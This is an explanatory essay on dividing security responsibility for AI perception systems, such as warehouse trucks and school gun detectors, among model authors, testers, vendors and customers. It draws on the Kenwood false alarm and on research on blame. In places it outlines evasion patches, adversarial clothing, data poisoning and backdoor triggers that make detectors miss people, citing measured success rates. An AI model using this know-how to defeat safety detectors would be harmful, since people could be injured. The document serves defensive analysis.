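# Dividing security responsibility for AI perception systems among engineers, testers, vendors and customers

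## What a perception system is and who has a hand in it

A perception system is a set of sensors, a trained model and the surrounding software that together identify what is present. A driverless car uses one to find pedestrians and lane markings, and some American schools run one over their security cameras to look for guns. Engineers build the model with machine learning, which means they show a program many labelled pictures and adjust it until its output matches the labels, rather than writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. A machine or a person then acts on the model's output, so an error can injure somebody, and the people who trained the model, tested it, sold it and used it may all have contributed. Dividing security responsibility means deciding which of them has to prevent, notice or repair each kind of failure.

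### From the scene to the action

In a hypothetical example, a warehouse runs 40 driverless trucks that must stop when their cameras detect a person. A small firm trained the model that recognises people. A vendor built the trucks that use this model, a separate team tested them, and the warehouse bought them.

A worker kneels beside a pallet to pick up a dropped box as a truck approaches. A camera on the truck (the sensor) turns light into a grid of numbers, and a cable or wireless link (the data channel) carries the grid to the computer that runs the model. The model returns a list of detections. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on the perception of driverless cars, represents each camera detection as a triple: a box around part of the picture, a label for what is in the box, and a confidence score. For the kneeling worker, the triple might be a box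 around the head and shoulders, the label "person" and a score of 0.55.

Whether the truck brakes depends on a number that a human chose. With the confidence threshold at 0.5 it stops. With the threshold at 0.6 it drives on, though the camera and the model are exactly the same. A low threshold has its own cost, since the trucks will also brake for coats on hooks and shrink-wrapped pallets, and a warehouse whose trucks stall all day will want somebody to turn the number up. (Nor does a score of 0.55 guarantee that the model is right 55% of the time. Somebody has to check scores against outcomes before reading them that way.)

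In the last stage, the system acts on its detections. In a vehicle, planning software uses them to choose a path, and control software turns the path into steering and braking. Khan and colleagues point out that each stage relies on the one before it being correct, so if the detector misses a person, the planner can choose a path through that person and the vehicle will follow it even if its controls work perfectly. Many makers add sensors to guard against this. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar works in fog and rain but gives a less detailed picture. Combining sensors requires a rule for reconciling them when they disagree, and that rule can fail or be targeted by an attacker.

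In other systems, people review the model's output before anyone acts on it. Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that searches the footage from a school's existing cameras for firearms. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that alerts above a set threshold go to Omnilert's own monitoring staff and then to school security personnel, who decide whether to involve the police. Maryland's Inspector General for Education, a state watchdog, found that in Baltimore County the monitoring staff filtered out 96% of the objects the software had flagged. Of the alerts that went on to the schools over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. These figures show how much of the sorting people did, but they are not error rates for the model, because some of the alerts that required no call involved replica weapons or objects worth a second look.

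### Accidents and attacks

Suppose the truck drives on and hits the worker. The system may have missed the worker because its training pictures contained few people on their knees, or because a colleague with a grudge had stuck a printed pattern on the worker's vest that lowers the detection score. The truck's log could contain the same record in both cases, a frame with no detection above the threshold.

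The US standards agency, NIST (2025), separates attacks from ordinary errors by leaving ordinary inaccuracy out of its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. The two are harder to tell apart in a running system. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020), which draws on full access to deployed systems with millions of users, concludes that defenders struggle to distinguish a new but real phenomenon from an attack because the models are statistical. The paper does identify one possible clue, which is that a doctored object on video tends to fool the model in some frames but not others. An unfamiliar object that nobody has tampered with might also fool the model intermittently, so this pattern is only a reason to investigate.

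The right repair depends on whether a failure was accidental or caused by an attacker. Training on more pictures of kneeling people should help with an accidental failure, but an attacker will look at the repair and try something else.

The pattern on the vest is an evasion attack, which changes what the system senses so that a finished model gives a wrong answer. A poisoning attack comes earlier and corrupts the training data so that the model learns something wrong, for instance that people in orange vests are shelving. NIST also counts direct tampering with the model's internal numbers as poisoning, which a supplier of model components could do. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, the trucks would pass every ordinary test but ignore anyone wearing a certain badge. The attacker usually needs access both during training, to plant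 the trigger, and later, to show it to the camera.

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it must defeat, and an attack of any of these kinds can be adaptive. Evtimov and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have repeatedly beaten defences with high benchmark scores. They also warn against assuming that every attacker is an expert, because cruder methods were more likely in the systems they examined and just as hard to stop. One such method, which they cite from earlier research, is projecting a picture of a pedestrian onto the road. The weakness was often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, where a more accurate model would not have helped.

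### Five parties and what each decides

| Party | Decisions it usually makes | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Model author: the engineers or team who choose the data and train the model | Which pictures to collect, how to label them, which mistakes to train hardest against | The small firm |
| Tester: whoever checks the model or the whole system, before or after release | Which conditions and attacks to try, what counts as a pass | The separate team |
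| Vendor: the firm that builds the model into a product and sells it | Which sensors to fit, the default threshold, what an alert looks like, the operating conditions it promises to support | The truck maker |
| Customer: the organisation that buys the system and runs it | Lighting and layout, the placement of any fixed cameras, where and when the system runs, who responds to an alert | The warehouse |
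| Affected people: those whom the system observes or can harm | Very little, beyond how they move and whether they report a near miss | Workers, visiting drivers |

In practice, as Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) point out in *What's my role?*, training data may come from several organisations, and much of the software comes from open-source projects and cloud services. Instructions can also be vague, as in their example of a request to "recognise road signs on UK roads in typical weather and light conditions". The model author and the tester each have to guess what "typical" covers.

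One firm may also fill several roles. Omnilert developed its software, sells it and staffs the first human review, so it is model author, vendor and part of the daily operation. Combining the roles of author and tester is riskier. Evtimov and colleagues treat it as settled security practice that a system's designers should not be its only security evaluators, because independent reviewers find problems the designers miss.

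A single decision can also involve two parties. Omnilert's software runs on cameras that schools already own, so a school's earlier choices about where to put them limit what the software can detect. A student injured in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville is suing Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system there. According to Matthews, the student alleges that the software missed the gunman's handgun and that Omnilert had not adequately disclosed limits related to camera placement, lighting and distance. No court has ruled on those allegations.

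### Four senses of "responsible"

People who argue over who was responsible for such a failure often use the word in different senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in 1968 with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* reprints. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, meaning that it was his job. He was also responsible for the loss of the ship because he caused it, although he held the winter storms responsible. A court then found him legally responsible.

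Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapt Hart's scheme into four senses. Role responsibility is the set of tasks and duties that belong to a party's job. Causal responsibility is having contributed to an outcome, whether or not at fault. Legal liability is being made by law to pay, or to be punished, for an outcome. Moral responsibility is deserving blame or praise for it. (Hart's own fourth sense was capacity, the mental ability to understand and control what one does. Porter and colleagues take that ability for granted in people.)

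Causal responsibility has the weakest requirements. A party is causally responsible if it was a necessary element in a set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. In Johnson's example, a driver who has a heart attack and runs a stop sign causes the crash but may deserve no blame. For moral responsibility, Porter and colleagues also require that the party could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. To deserve blame, it must also have fallen short of a duty or a general standard of care. They treat causation as necessary for legal liability too, which seems slightly too strong. Ryan and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, observe that the law can hold one party liable for another's act even if it did nothing to cause the outcome. For Porter and colleagues, a machine can have tasks and cause harm but cannot bear duties, liability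 or blame, so an inquiry has to look beyond the model.

A false alarm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on October 20, 2025 shows how the senses of "perception system" can differ in practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. Omnilert issued an alert at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's resource officer, who called the local precinct, and the first police officer arrived at 7:23. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises the students' allegation that eight officers, several with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched four Black teenagers who had been eating Doritos after football practice. The officers found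 no weapon.

The causes include the software, the Omnilert staff who forwarded the alert, the principal, and the officer who phoned the precinct. They also include the way 16-year-old Taki Allen was holding his hand, so being responsible in the causal sense implies little blame.

The list is much shorter when drawn up by role. The district assigns the decision to validate or cancel an alert to its Department of School Safety, and other administrators receive notifications only "for awareness purposes". The safety officials did their job within two minutes. The principal set off the police response, although deciding on one was not the principal's job. Government Technology reported that Omnilert called the alert a false positive and said the system had responded as designed. That may well be true, since the software's task was to pass possible guns to humans for review, but it doesn't establish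 whether the design was good enough.

Whether the principal deserves blame depends largely on what the principal knew or should have known. According to the Baltimore Banner's report on the inspector general's findings, the principal opened the alert from a text message, played the video and enlarged the image. Investigators found that a user who did this on a phone could overlook the cancellation. The principal reported noticing it only after the police had cleared the grounds. Officials said that principals had received in-person training, but the inspector general could not verify this because nobody produced attendance logs. If it was reasonable for the principal to miss the cancellation, some of the blame belongs to whoever designed the notification and whoever was supposed to run the training.

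Legal liability is still undecided. In November 2026 the students sued Omnilert, the school system, the school board, the police department, the principal and a school safety officer. A court could order one defendant to pay without finding it the most to blame.

Nothing suggests that anyone meant to deceive the Kenwood cameras. But someone who wanted armed police at a school could exploit the same communication failure, in which a principal doesn't learn that an alert has been cancelled. Retraining the model would not fix that failure.

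### The problem of many hands

The long list of Kenwood defendants is an example of what the political theorist Dennis Thompson calls the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980) first described the problem among public officials, so many of whom contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, extends the argument to large organisations and explains why blaming only individuals or only the organisation fails. Blaming only individuals punishes some who could not have prevented the harm, or lets a leader "take responsibility" without consequences. Blaming only the organisation makes all its members equally guilty or excuses them all. Either way, people lose the incentive to be careful about the part they control.

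Thompson does not think that the problem excuses individuals. Thompson rejects the common excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing, because if it worked for one person it would work for all the others, and nobody would be responsible. Ignorance is also a poor excuse when an official should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. By that standard, whoever designed the Kenwood procedure would have difficulty pleading ignorance. The Baltimore Banner reports that fifteen people received the notification, ten of them in the police department, and with so many recipients it was foreseeable that one would act on an alert that others had already cancelled.

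Even when everyone is blamed fairly, the harm may be greater than the sum of their individual faults. Thompson's remedy is to name particular overseers who must monitor the structure and correct it, so that someone can be held to account next time. This adds still more people, "but with more precisely defined responsibilities". Overseers should be both independent and well informed, though Thompson concedes that these requirements are in tension. In the warehouse, the testing team is independent but may never have seen how workers really cut through the aisles, while a floor manager sees it every day but reports to the person who wants the trucks moving.

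Appointing an overseer is harder when the people involved work for separate firms, as they usually do with machine learning, because no single boss can make the appointment. Ryan and colleagues consider it infeasible to record every decision that might affect safety. They propose mapping the main duties early and checking the map for duties that conflict, that two parties both hold, or that nobody holds.

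The warehouse could easily have a responsibility that nobody holds. Say the small firm recommends a threshold of 0.5 and the testers approve the trucks at that setting. The vendor later hears complaints about needless stops and ships an update that raises the threshold to 0.6. The warehouse installs the update, as a careful customer should. Each of the four can give a sensible account of what it did, but nobody was responsible for checking that the trucks still ran at the approved setting, so the truck no longer stops for the kneeling worker.

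## Why the model's author is often blamed, and when that is fair

After an accident like the one in the warehouse, somebody will ask who made the model that missed the worker. The claim that the model's author usually takes the blame for such failures confuses blame with the expectation that the author will do most of the work of preventing them. There is fairly good evidence that experts, at least, have this expectation. The evidence about blame is mixed, and some of it suggests that people blame whoever was nearest to the machine more than whoever trained the model.

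### What experts expect of developers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 kinds of AI risk, run between September and November 2025. A Delphi study is a survey repeated in rounds, so that participants can see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and revise their own. The study recruited 272 experts in 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and for each one they scored seven kinds of actor from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible").

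Experts gave developers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, median responsibility scores of 4 to 5 on nearly every risk. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored 4 to 5 on most risks. Affected people scored 2 to 3 on most risks, although the same experts rated them among the most vulnerable. One expert wrote that affected people lack the leverage to reduce the risk, and that holding them responsible would misplace accountability.

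These scores measure responsibility, not blame. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation (how far an actor should take the lead on a risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (how far it contributes to the harm). Obligation is close to role responsibility and causal influence is close to causal responsibility, two of the four senses that Porter and colleagues list. Capability matches none of the four, and the definition leaves out the other two, legal liability and moral responsibility.

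The experts gave a single score for responsibility as a whole, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. An expert could give a developer a 5 because it caused a weakness or because only its staff could repair it, and the results would not show which. In the warehouse example, these two kinds of responsibility fall to different companies. The small firm is best able to measure how a threshold of 0.6 affects the detection of kneeling workers, but the vendor raised the threshold.

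Where the experts worked also matters. Of the 227 whose type of employer the study lists, 156 worked at universities or other research organisations, only nine at frontier AI companies, and twelve in governments, which also got high scores. The panel could still be right, but its members were mostly assigning work to organisations other than their own.

Attacks on AI systems were one of the 24 risks, and 103 of the experts said the subject was one of their fields. The study's definition includes manipulation that causes unsafe outputs, so it covers an evasion attack on a camera. One participant said the consensus was that model developers are primarily responsible for security, and called this "wrong-headed". This expert argued that the vulnerability is in the system, not the model, so whoever deploys the model has to manage its security. A developer that runs its own model as a service would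 be responsible for it as a deployer. The expert added that nobody expects a system to secure itself, and that even ordinary software vendors are difficult to hold responsible for their vulnerabilities.

The point about systems is often right. Evtimov and colleagues often found the weakness in the ordinary code that combined several models' outputs, and a model's author who never saw that code could hardly have fixed it. The rest of the argument is weaker. The developer is a firm with engineers who can secure the model, so nobody is asking the model to secure itself. Even if software vendors usually escape responsibility for their bugs, their customers may reasonably want that to change. Still, the dissenter was probably not alone, because the researchers chose which comments to print partly for reflecting patterns across several experts.

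Another expert, commenting on unreliable systems in general, suggested a more workable division, in which deployers are primarily responsible for matching a system to a suitable use. Developers have to say clearly what a model can do, which the expert said they don't do now. They also have to make it reliable on rare inputs, so that a sensible decision to deploy it doesn't end badly.

Perception models often come from specialised firms, and the panel scored those firms separately from the general-purpose developers. MIT's *AI Developer (Specialized AI)* gives the example of Aidoc, which makes AI for radiology. The small firm in the warehouse and Omnilert would belong in the same group. Giving them the general-purpose developers' scores would be a mistake, because Saeri and colleagues justify those scores partly on the grounds that a single general-purpose model can help with cyberattacks,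 disinformation and weapons, so one safeguard can reduce many harms at once. A safeguard on a detector that finds people in front of trucks would reduce far fewer.

At least one expert rated specialised developers as primarily responsible, arguing that they decide a model's structure and critical parameters, including default settings. But in the warehouse the vendor sets the default threshold, so by this reasoning the vendor bears some of the responsibility.

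The scores in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* cannot show how much responsibility each party bears. The paper defines a deployer as any organisation that puts AI into a product for customers or uses it internally, so the truck maker and the warehouse share a single score. Testers have no category of their own.

### Why people look to the author first

The model is the part of the system that visibly fails, so its author is often blamed. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, explains this using the sociologist Michel Callon's idea that when many people's work has to pass through one point, whatever occupies that point comes to represent them all. Singhal is writing about frontier AI, where a model's behaviour combines the work of the people who produced its data, ranked its outputs and set its safety thresholds. The contributors to a person detector are just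 as hard to see. The truck's log contains a frame with no detection, but no record of the meeting at which the vendor decided to raise the threshold. The headline on Simpson's account of the Kenwood alarm mentions the AI flagging the Doritos but not the cancelled alert.

Singhal draws a conclusion from this that counts against the claim about authors. If people say only that the model failed, their explanation blames the model, and everyone behind it, including the author, escapes blame. Visibility gets the author into trouble only when somebody asks who trained the model, and with the vendor's name on the truck, people may well look no further than the vendor.

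A sounder reason to look at the model early is that, as Singhal points out, all copies of a model share its defects. Reliability engineers call this common-mode failure. A forklift driver who doesn't look affects only one truck, but if the small firm collected too few pictures of people kneeling, all 40 trucks have the same blind spot, and so do the trucks in every other warehouse that bought them. It is sensible for investigators to start with the model, provided they also look beyond it.

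The author is also closest to many of the choices that matter. A customer who receives a finished model usually can't inspect the training pictures or their labels. Saeri and colleagues compare this reasoning to product liability, which holds those nearest to the design accountable. The strength of the argument depends on what the author knew. An engineer told to make a detector work in "typical" conditions, as in the example from Ryan and colleagues, is close to the design but may know little about where the system will run.

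Academic work on defences pushes in the same direction, because so much of it concerns training. The best-known method is adversarial training, which Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) put into its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a training picture, $y$ is its correct label, and $f_\theta$ is the model, with internal numbers $\theta$. The maximum inside the brackets is the worst error $L$ that an attacker can cause with a change $\delta$ no larger than a limit $\varepsilon$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make that error as small as possible on average. The engineers attack each picture themselves and train the model to give the right answer anyway.

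On a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, an ordinarily trained model classified 95.2% of clean pictures correctly and 3.5% of attacked ones. With adversarial training, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. This defence helps a lot, and later methods have done better, but it still lowers accuracy on clean pictures somewhat and many attacks still work.

Only someone with the training data and the means to retrain the model can use this defence, so a reader who learns about security from this literature will naturally think of the model's author when assigning responsibility. The formula does not account for camera placement, the confidence threshold or the fatigue of the person reviewing alerts.

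### What customers and engineers assume

Customers have tended to leave security to their suppliers. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, and 25 of the organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Security staff often assumed that the algorithms in popular software libraries were already safe from manipulation. Organisations that rented machine learning as a service expected the provider to have made it robust.

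The engineers on the supplying side often saw things differently. *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy"* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) takes its title from one of 21 interviews with data scientists and data engineers. The researchers wanted to know why companies so rarely used the available defences. Others had mostly blamed ignorance, which was part of the reason, but the interviewees also had trouble judging how much risk they faced and worked in organisations that rewarded other goals.

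*Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (Widder and Nafus, 2023) found something similar for a wider range of harms. It drew on interviews with 27 AI engineers in industry, universities and open-source projects, who built modules that other people would combine into products. The engineers often regarded the questions in responsible-AI guidelines as outside their agency, capability or responsibility, and thought the work belonged to whoever came before or after them in the chain. Obligation and capability, which these engineers often said they lacked, were two of the Delphi panel's three reasons for holding developers responsible.

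Incentives may explain some of this. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* and found that organisations put more defences in place if they had encountered threats or expected to become a target. A small firm that supplies a detector to a truck maker might not consider itself a target, because the person with the grudge works in another company's warehouse.

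All four studies are at least three years old and describe an industry that had less experience of attacks than it has now. More recent evidence suggests that suppliers still define their duties narrowly. In Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026), security researchers describe reporting flaws in products that included AI browsers and agents. Almost all the vendors replied that they were responsible for the security of the model, and that user error, browser security and instructions hidden in web pages were out of scope. This is a commentary by people in the security business, and none of the products was a perception system, but a truck maker's supplier could just as easily say that it isn't responsible for the threshold or the camera.

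A customer may think the supplier has dealt with attacks while the engineer thinks attacks are somebody else's field, and this misunderstanding can go unnoticed for years. It is often just as unclear who is responsible for testing the whole system. After the first successful attack, the model's author looks negligent. Sometimes the author was negligent, but it is also possible that nobody ever agreed who was responsible for dealing with attacks.

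### When the nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes cases in which the human operator is blamed instead. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses the term for an operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the technology's reputation.

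One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room indicated only that the system had sent the signal to close it, and the operators thought the valve was shut. The presidential commission that investigated said that inappropriate action by the operators was the major factor in turning the incident into a serious accident. It also listed reasons for their actions, including poor training and the design of the control room.

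The principal at Kenwood was in a similar position, and an account of that evening which ends with the principal's mistake leaves out the design of the notification. (In driving, the usual example is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where prosecutors charged Uber's safety driver but not Uber.)

Doctors may face the same problem. Lawton, Morgan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence*, consider the common arrangement in which software makes a recommendation and a clinician accepts or rejects it. The clinician becomes a "sense check" on a system they may not understand well enough to check, and remains legally accountable for the decision. A radiologist who makes the wrong decision will have to explain it, whether they followed the software or overruled it. Lawton and colleagues warn of this risk but don't count cases in which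 it has happened. The arrangement is close to the one at Omnilert's customers, where a person has to approve what the software has flagged.

Singhal calls the habit of blaming the model a mirror image of Elish's crumple zone, in which the operator takes the blame. The effect on the model's author is much the same, because in both cases people stop looking before they reach whoever trained the model.

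### Experiments on blame

Case studies can't show how common either pattern is, because researchers choose cases that make their point. Psychologists have therefore asked people to read about invented crashes and say who is to blame.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave participants stories about cars with a primary driver and a secondary driver who could take over. Either could be a human or a machine, and a pedestrian always died. In some stories, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver intervened and hit the pedestrian, so only the secondary driver had made a mistake. In others, the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to intervene, so both had made mistakes. When only one driver was at fault, participants blamed that driver more, whether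 human or machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

Later experiments seem at first to contradict this. *Blame attribution asymmetry in human-automation cooperation* (Liu and Du, 2022) reports four experiments with 1,045 participants, who judged crashes caused by the automation more harshly than equivalent crashes caused by the human, and put more blame on the automation and its creators. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) varied the difficulty of the situation and found that people made allowances for it but still blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers.

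The results are consistent because the two teams made different comparisons. Liu and Du compared separate crashes, each with a single culprit. In the stories where Awad and colleagues found leniency towards the machine, a human in the same crash had also made a mistake and could take some of the blame. This suggests that a model's author should expect more blame when a truck brakes or fails to brake by itself than when a person reviews every alert. If so, adding a human reviewer would reduce the author's share of the blame even if the reviewer catches very little, which is an uncomfortable incentive for someone designing a school gun detector.

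De Freitas, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that a maker can be blamed even when its vehicle did nothing wrong. In the three experiments of *Public perception and autonomous vehicle liability*, people read about accidents in which somebody else was at fault. The automated car stood out more than a human-driven one, so participants found it easier to imagine how it might have behaved differently, and they held its maker more liable. Because the car was not at fault, this is the best evidence that being conspicuous attracts blame by itself.

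All of these studies used short written stories, and people may judge differently after seeing a real victim or hearing weeks of evidence. The participants were also judging cars and the firms behind them, and the stories didn't include the supplier that trained the pedestrian detector. So the experiments give some idea of how the public would treat the truck maker, but very little of how it would treat the small firm.

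### When blaming the author is fair

A reasonable test is whether the author could have known about the weakness, could have done something about it, and could have done so more cheaply than anyone else. The first two requirements, knowledge and control, come from the conditions for moral responsibility that Porter and colleagues set out. The third comes from accident law. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost.

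Judging a model's author by what they could have known is stricter than judging them by what they knew. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) showed that people could hide from a widely used person detector by holding up a printed pattern, so an author who sells a person detector today should know about such patterns. Facts about a particular site are harder for an author to know. The small firm could have guessed that warehouse workers kneel, and confirmed it in an afternoon on site, but somebody would have had to tell it that one customer would start running the trucks in a cold store where everybody wears a hooded suit.

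The author's options depend on its access to the system in use. The small firm can collect more pictures, train against known patterns and publish the conditions in which the model does badly. It can't adjust the threshold on someone else's trucks, and it may never see footage from the warehouse. A successful attack also doesn't prove that the author was careless. The adversarially trained model that Madry and colleagues built still got more than half of the attacked pictures wrong, and an adaptive attacker will look for those cases. A fairer test is whether the author took the precautions that a competent firm would have taken.

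Who can prevent an accident more cheaply depends heavily on how many customers share the model. Suppose that retraining the detector to cope with printed patterns costs the small firm $150,000, and that a warehouse could get the same protection for $4,000 by issuing plain vests and checking them. If 100 warehouses use the model, retraining costs $1,500 for each of them, and the author should do it. With ten warehouses it costs $15,000 each, and the vests are cheaper. The break-even point is between 37 and 38 warehouses, and it doubles to 75 if retraining prevents only half as many accidents as the vests do. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the case against the developer of a general-purpose model is usually stronger than the case against a firm with a handful of clients.

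An author could abuse this part of the test. Suppose the small firm had noticed that its model ignored people on their knees, shipped it without telling the warehouse, and argued after the accident that a painted walkway would have cost the warehouse less than retraining. Even if that were true, the warehouse had no reason to paint a walkway for a problem it had never heard of. Cost is a good guide to who should carry out a repair, but it doesn't excuse an author from giving a warning, which costs almost nothing and which often only the author can give. The Delphi expert who wanted developers to communicate what their models can do was making a very modest request.

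Who is to blame for the kneeling worker's case depends on why the truck drove on. If the training pictures contained hardly any kneeling people, it is fair to blame the small firm, because it chose the pictures and no one else could easily have seen what was missing. The testers would share the blame if they tested only with people standing up. If the truck drove on because the vendor set a higher threshold, the small firm did its part by recommending 0.5. It would deserve some blame only if it knew how quickly detections drop above that setting and didn't mention it.

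The Kenwood case is harder to judge because Omnilert filled several roles. As the model's author, it could have known that the software would sometimes flag harmless objects, and it addressed this with human review, which worked. If Omnilert also designed the notification, it could have made the cancellation impossible to miss for much less than the cost of a better model, and it would be fair to blame the company for not doing so. But it would then be at fault as the vendor, for a reason that has little to do with the quality of its model.

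## Assigning each point of attack to someone who can defend it

Whoever designed the Kenwood notification could also have fixed it, because they controlled the software that sent it. Defending against deliberate attack depends on the same kind of control, since a party can protect a component only if it can change it. *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?* (Gupta and Dasgupta, 2021), a short discussion paper, uses this idea to divide the work among professions. It follows an input from the physical world through a finished system, marks where an attacker could interfere, and considers whose expertise fits each point.

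### Six points of attack and the professions that fit them

| Point of attack | Defence | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Changed input: somebody alters what the sensor will record | Process the input before the model receives it | System and software developers |
| Sensor or input device | Testing and reliability checks | Operations staff, who install, run and monitor software |
| Communication channel | Network defences and encryption | Network and IT security staff |
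| Operating system | Intrusion detection and access control | Network and IT security staff |
| Model structure | Formal methods (mathematical proofs about what a program can do) | Data scientists and machine-learning scientists |
| Adaptive attack | Models that keep changing and learning | Data scientists, together with network staff |

Software developers can deal with a changed input because they write the code that handles a picture before the model receives it. In the warehouse, they could add a filter that blurs or blanks a suspicious patch on a vest, without retraining the model. Data scientists could retrain the model instead, but Gupta and Dasgupta consider this impractical for systems already in use, since each new attack would require more training and an update to every installed copy. Network staff can't help because the picture is misleading before it enters any cable, and encryption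 would deliver it intact.

The paper's example of an attack on the sensor is a sticker on the lens of a security camera. Operations staff can catch this because they monitor the devices every day and can compare a camera's picture with yesterday's. A data scientist who receives only image files may never see the lens. But Gupta and Dasgupta also say that defending the sensor requires knowledge of hardware and firmware (the software built into a device), which operations staff often lack. They could more easily replace a camera with a dirty lens than identify one with altered firmware.

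Network and IT security staff are responsible for both the channel and the operating system, because they hold the encryption keys and decide who may log in. This work requires little expertise in machine learning. An intruder who controls the link from the camera could replace the whole picture with one of an empty aisle, and an intruder on the truck's computer could delete the detection or switch off the developers' filter. Gupta and Dasgupta think such an intruder would use a specially designed disturbance only if limited to slight changes to the data. Slight changes would work better here than in the physical world, because dust and glare would not interfere with them.

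The model's structure worried Gupta and Dasgupta most. Someone could plant a backdoor before delivery, and a network engineer who can't see inside the model has little chance of finding it. Data scientists can see inside. Gupta and Dasgupta list formal methods in their table, but in the discussion they suggest thorough testing and comparing the model's output with that of another AI system. A tester or a truck maker could do either without seeing inside the model, so data scientists are needed to repair a backdoor, but others can also look for one.

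Adaptive attacks fit awkwardly into the last row because an adaptive attack isn't a place in the system. Gupta and Dasgupta have in mind an attacker who tries many inputs to learn where the model's answer changes. Data scientists can respond by changing the model regularly, and network staff can watch for probing queries. This might work for a model that customers reach over the internet. But somebody who holds up printed patterns in front of a warehouse truck sends no queries, and only the people on the floor would see this. Changing the model often can also be difficult. Evtimov and colleagues found that other code often depended on a model's outputs following a particular distribution, which delayed updates and left known weaknesses in place for long periods.

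### Missing attacks and missing parties

Gupta and Dasgupta leave out poisoning because it happens before a system is in use. However, they include backdoors, which are also planted before use and overlap with poisoning. *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) treats a backdoor as a type of poisoning in which the attacker adds training examples that contain the trigger. In one study that Khan and colleagues surveyed, the trigger was an ordinary traffic cone, which misled a lane detector.

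Poisoning needs its own row because different people have access to the data and the model. Duddu and colleagues point out that those who own or supply training data can't change the model's settings, while a firm that provides the model could build a backdoor into its structure. In the warehouse example, an agency that labels pictures for the small firm could mislabel people in orange vests but couldn't alter the model directly.

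A poisoning attack can also make a later evasion attack easier. Poisoned pictures can add to the rare cases in a dataset, and research that Duddu and colleagues review found that models were easier to fool on rare cases. The people guarding the cameras might then face an evasion attack that works unusually well because someone poisoned the data months earlier at another company.

A more serious problem is that the table lists professions, not organisations. The truck maker's network engineers can secure the link between a truck's camera and its computer, while the warehouse's network engineers run the wireless network that carries updates to the trucks. "Network and IT security" describes both groups, so after a break-in each could blame the other.

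The table also has no column for whoever checks a defence, so a developer could end up judging their own filter. It omits the warehouse manager, who can decide what everybody on the site wears without knowing anything about machine learning. Gupta and Dasgupta call for more communication among the roles, but they don't specify who should inform whom.

### Input filters and adaptive attackers

The table's first row relies on filters, and recent tests show fairly clearly when they work. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared defences against patches that hide people from detectors, using 94 kinds of patch and 11 detectors. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision, a measure of how completely and accurately they found people, was about 31%. The best defence, which locates patches and masks them, raised it to 77%. Another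 strong filter took about 30 seconds per picture, during which a truck moving at one metre per second would travel about 30 metres.

These patches were designed to beat the detectors without taking the defences into account. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass the existing defences, although those that used complex or partly random models resisted the attacks better.

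Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, showed how badly filters can do against such an attacker. They designed one shirt and one pair of trousers to beat a whole group of defended detectors, then filmed two people turning around in them. The clothes hid the wearers from an undefended detector in 96% of the pictures, and from each of nine defended versions in more than 64%. Five of the nine defences were input filters. A software developer who installed any one of these would have done what the table recommends and still have had a detector that usually missed the wearer. (The researchers ignored detections with scores of 0.5 or less. At the truck maker's threshold of 0.6, the same detector would have missed the wearers at least as often.)

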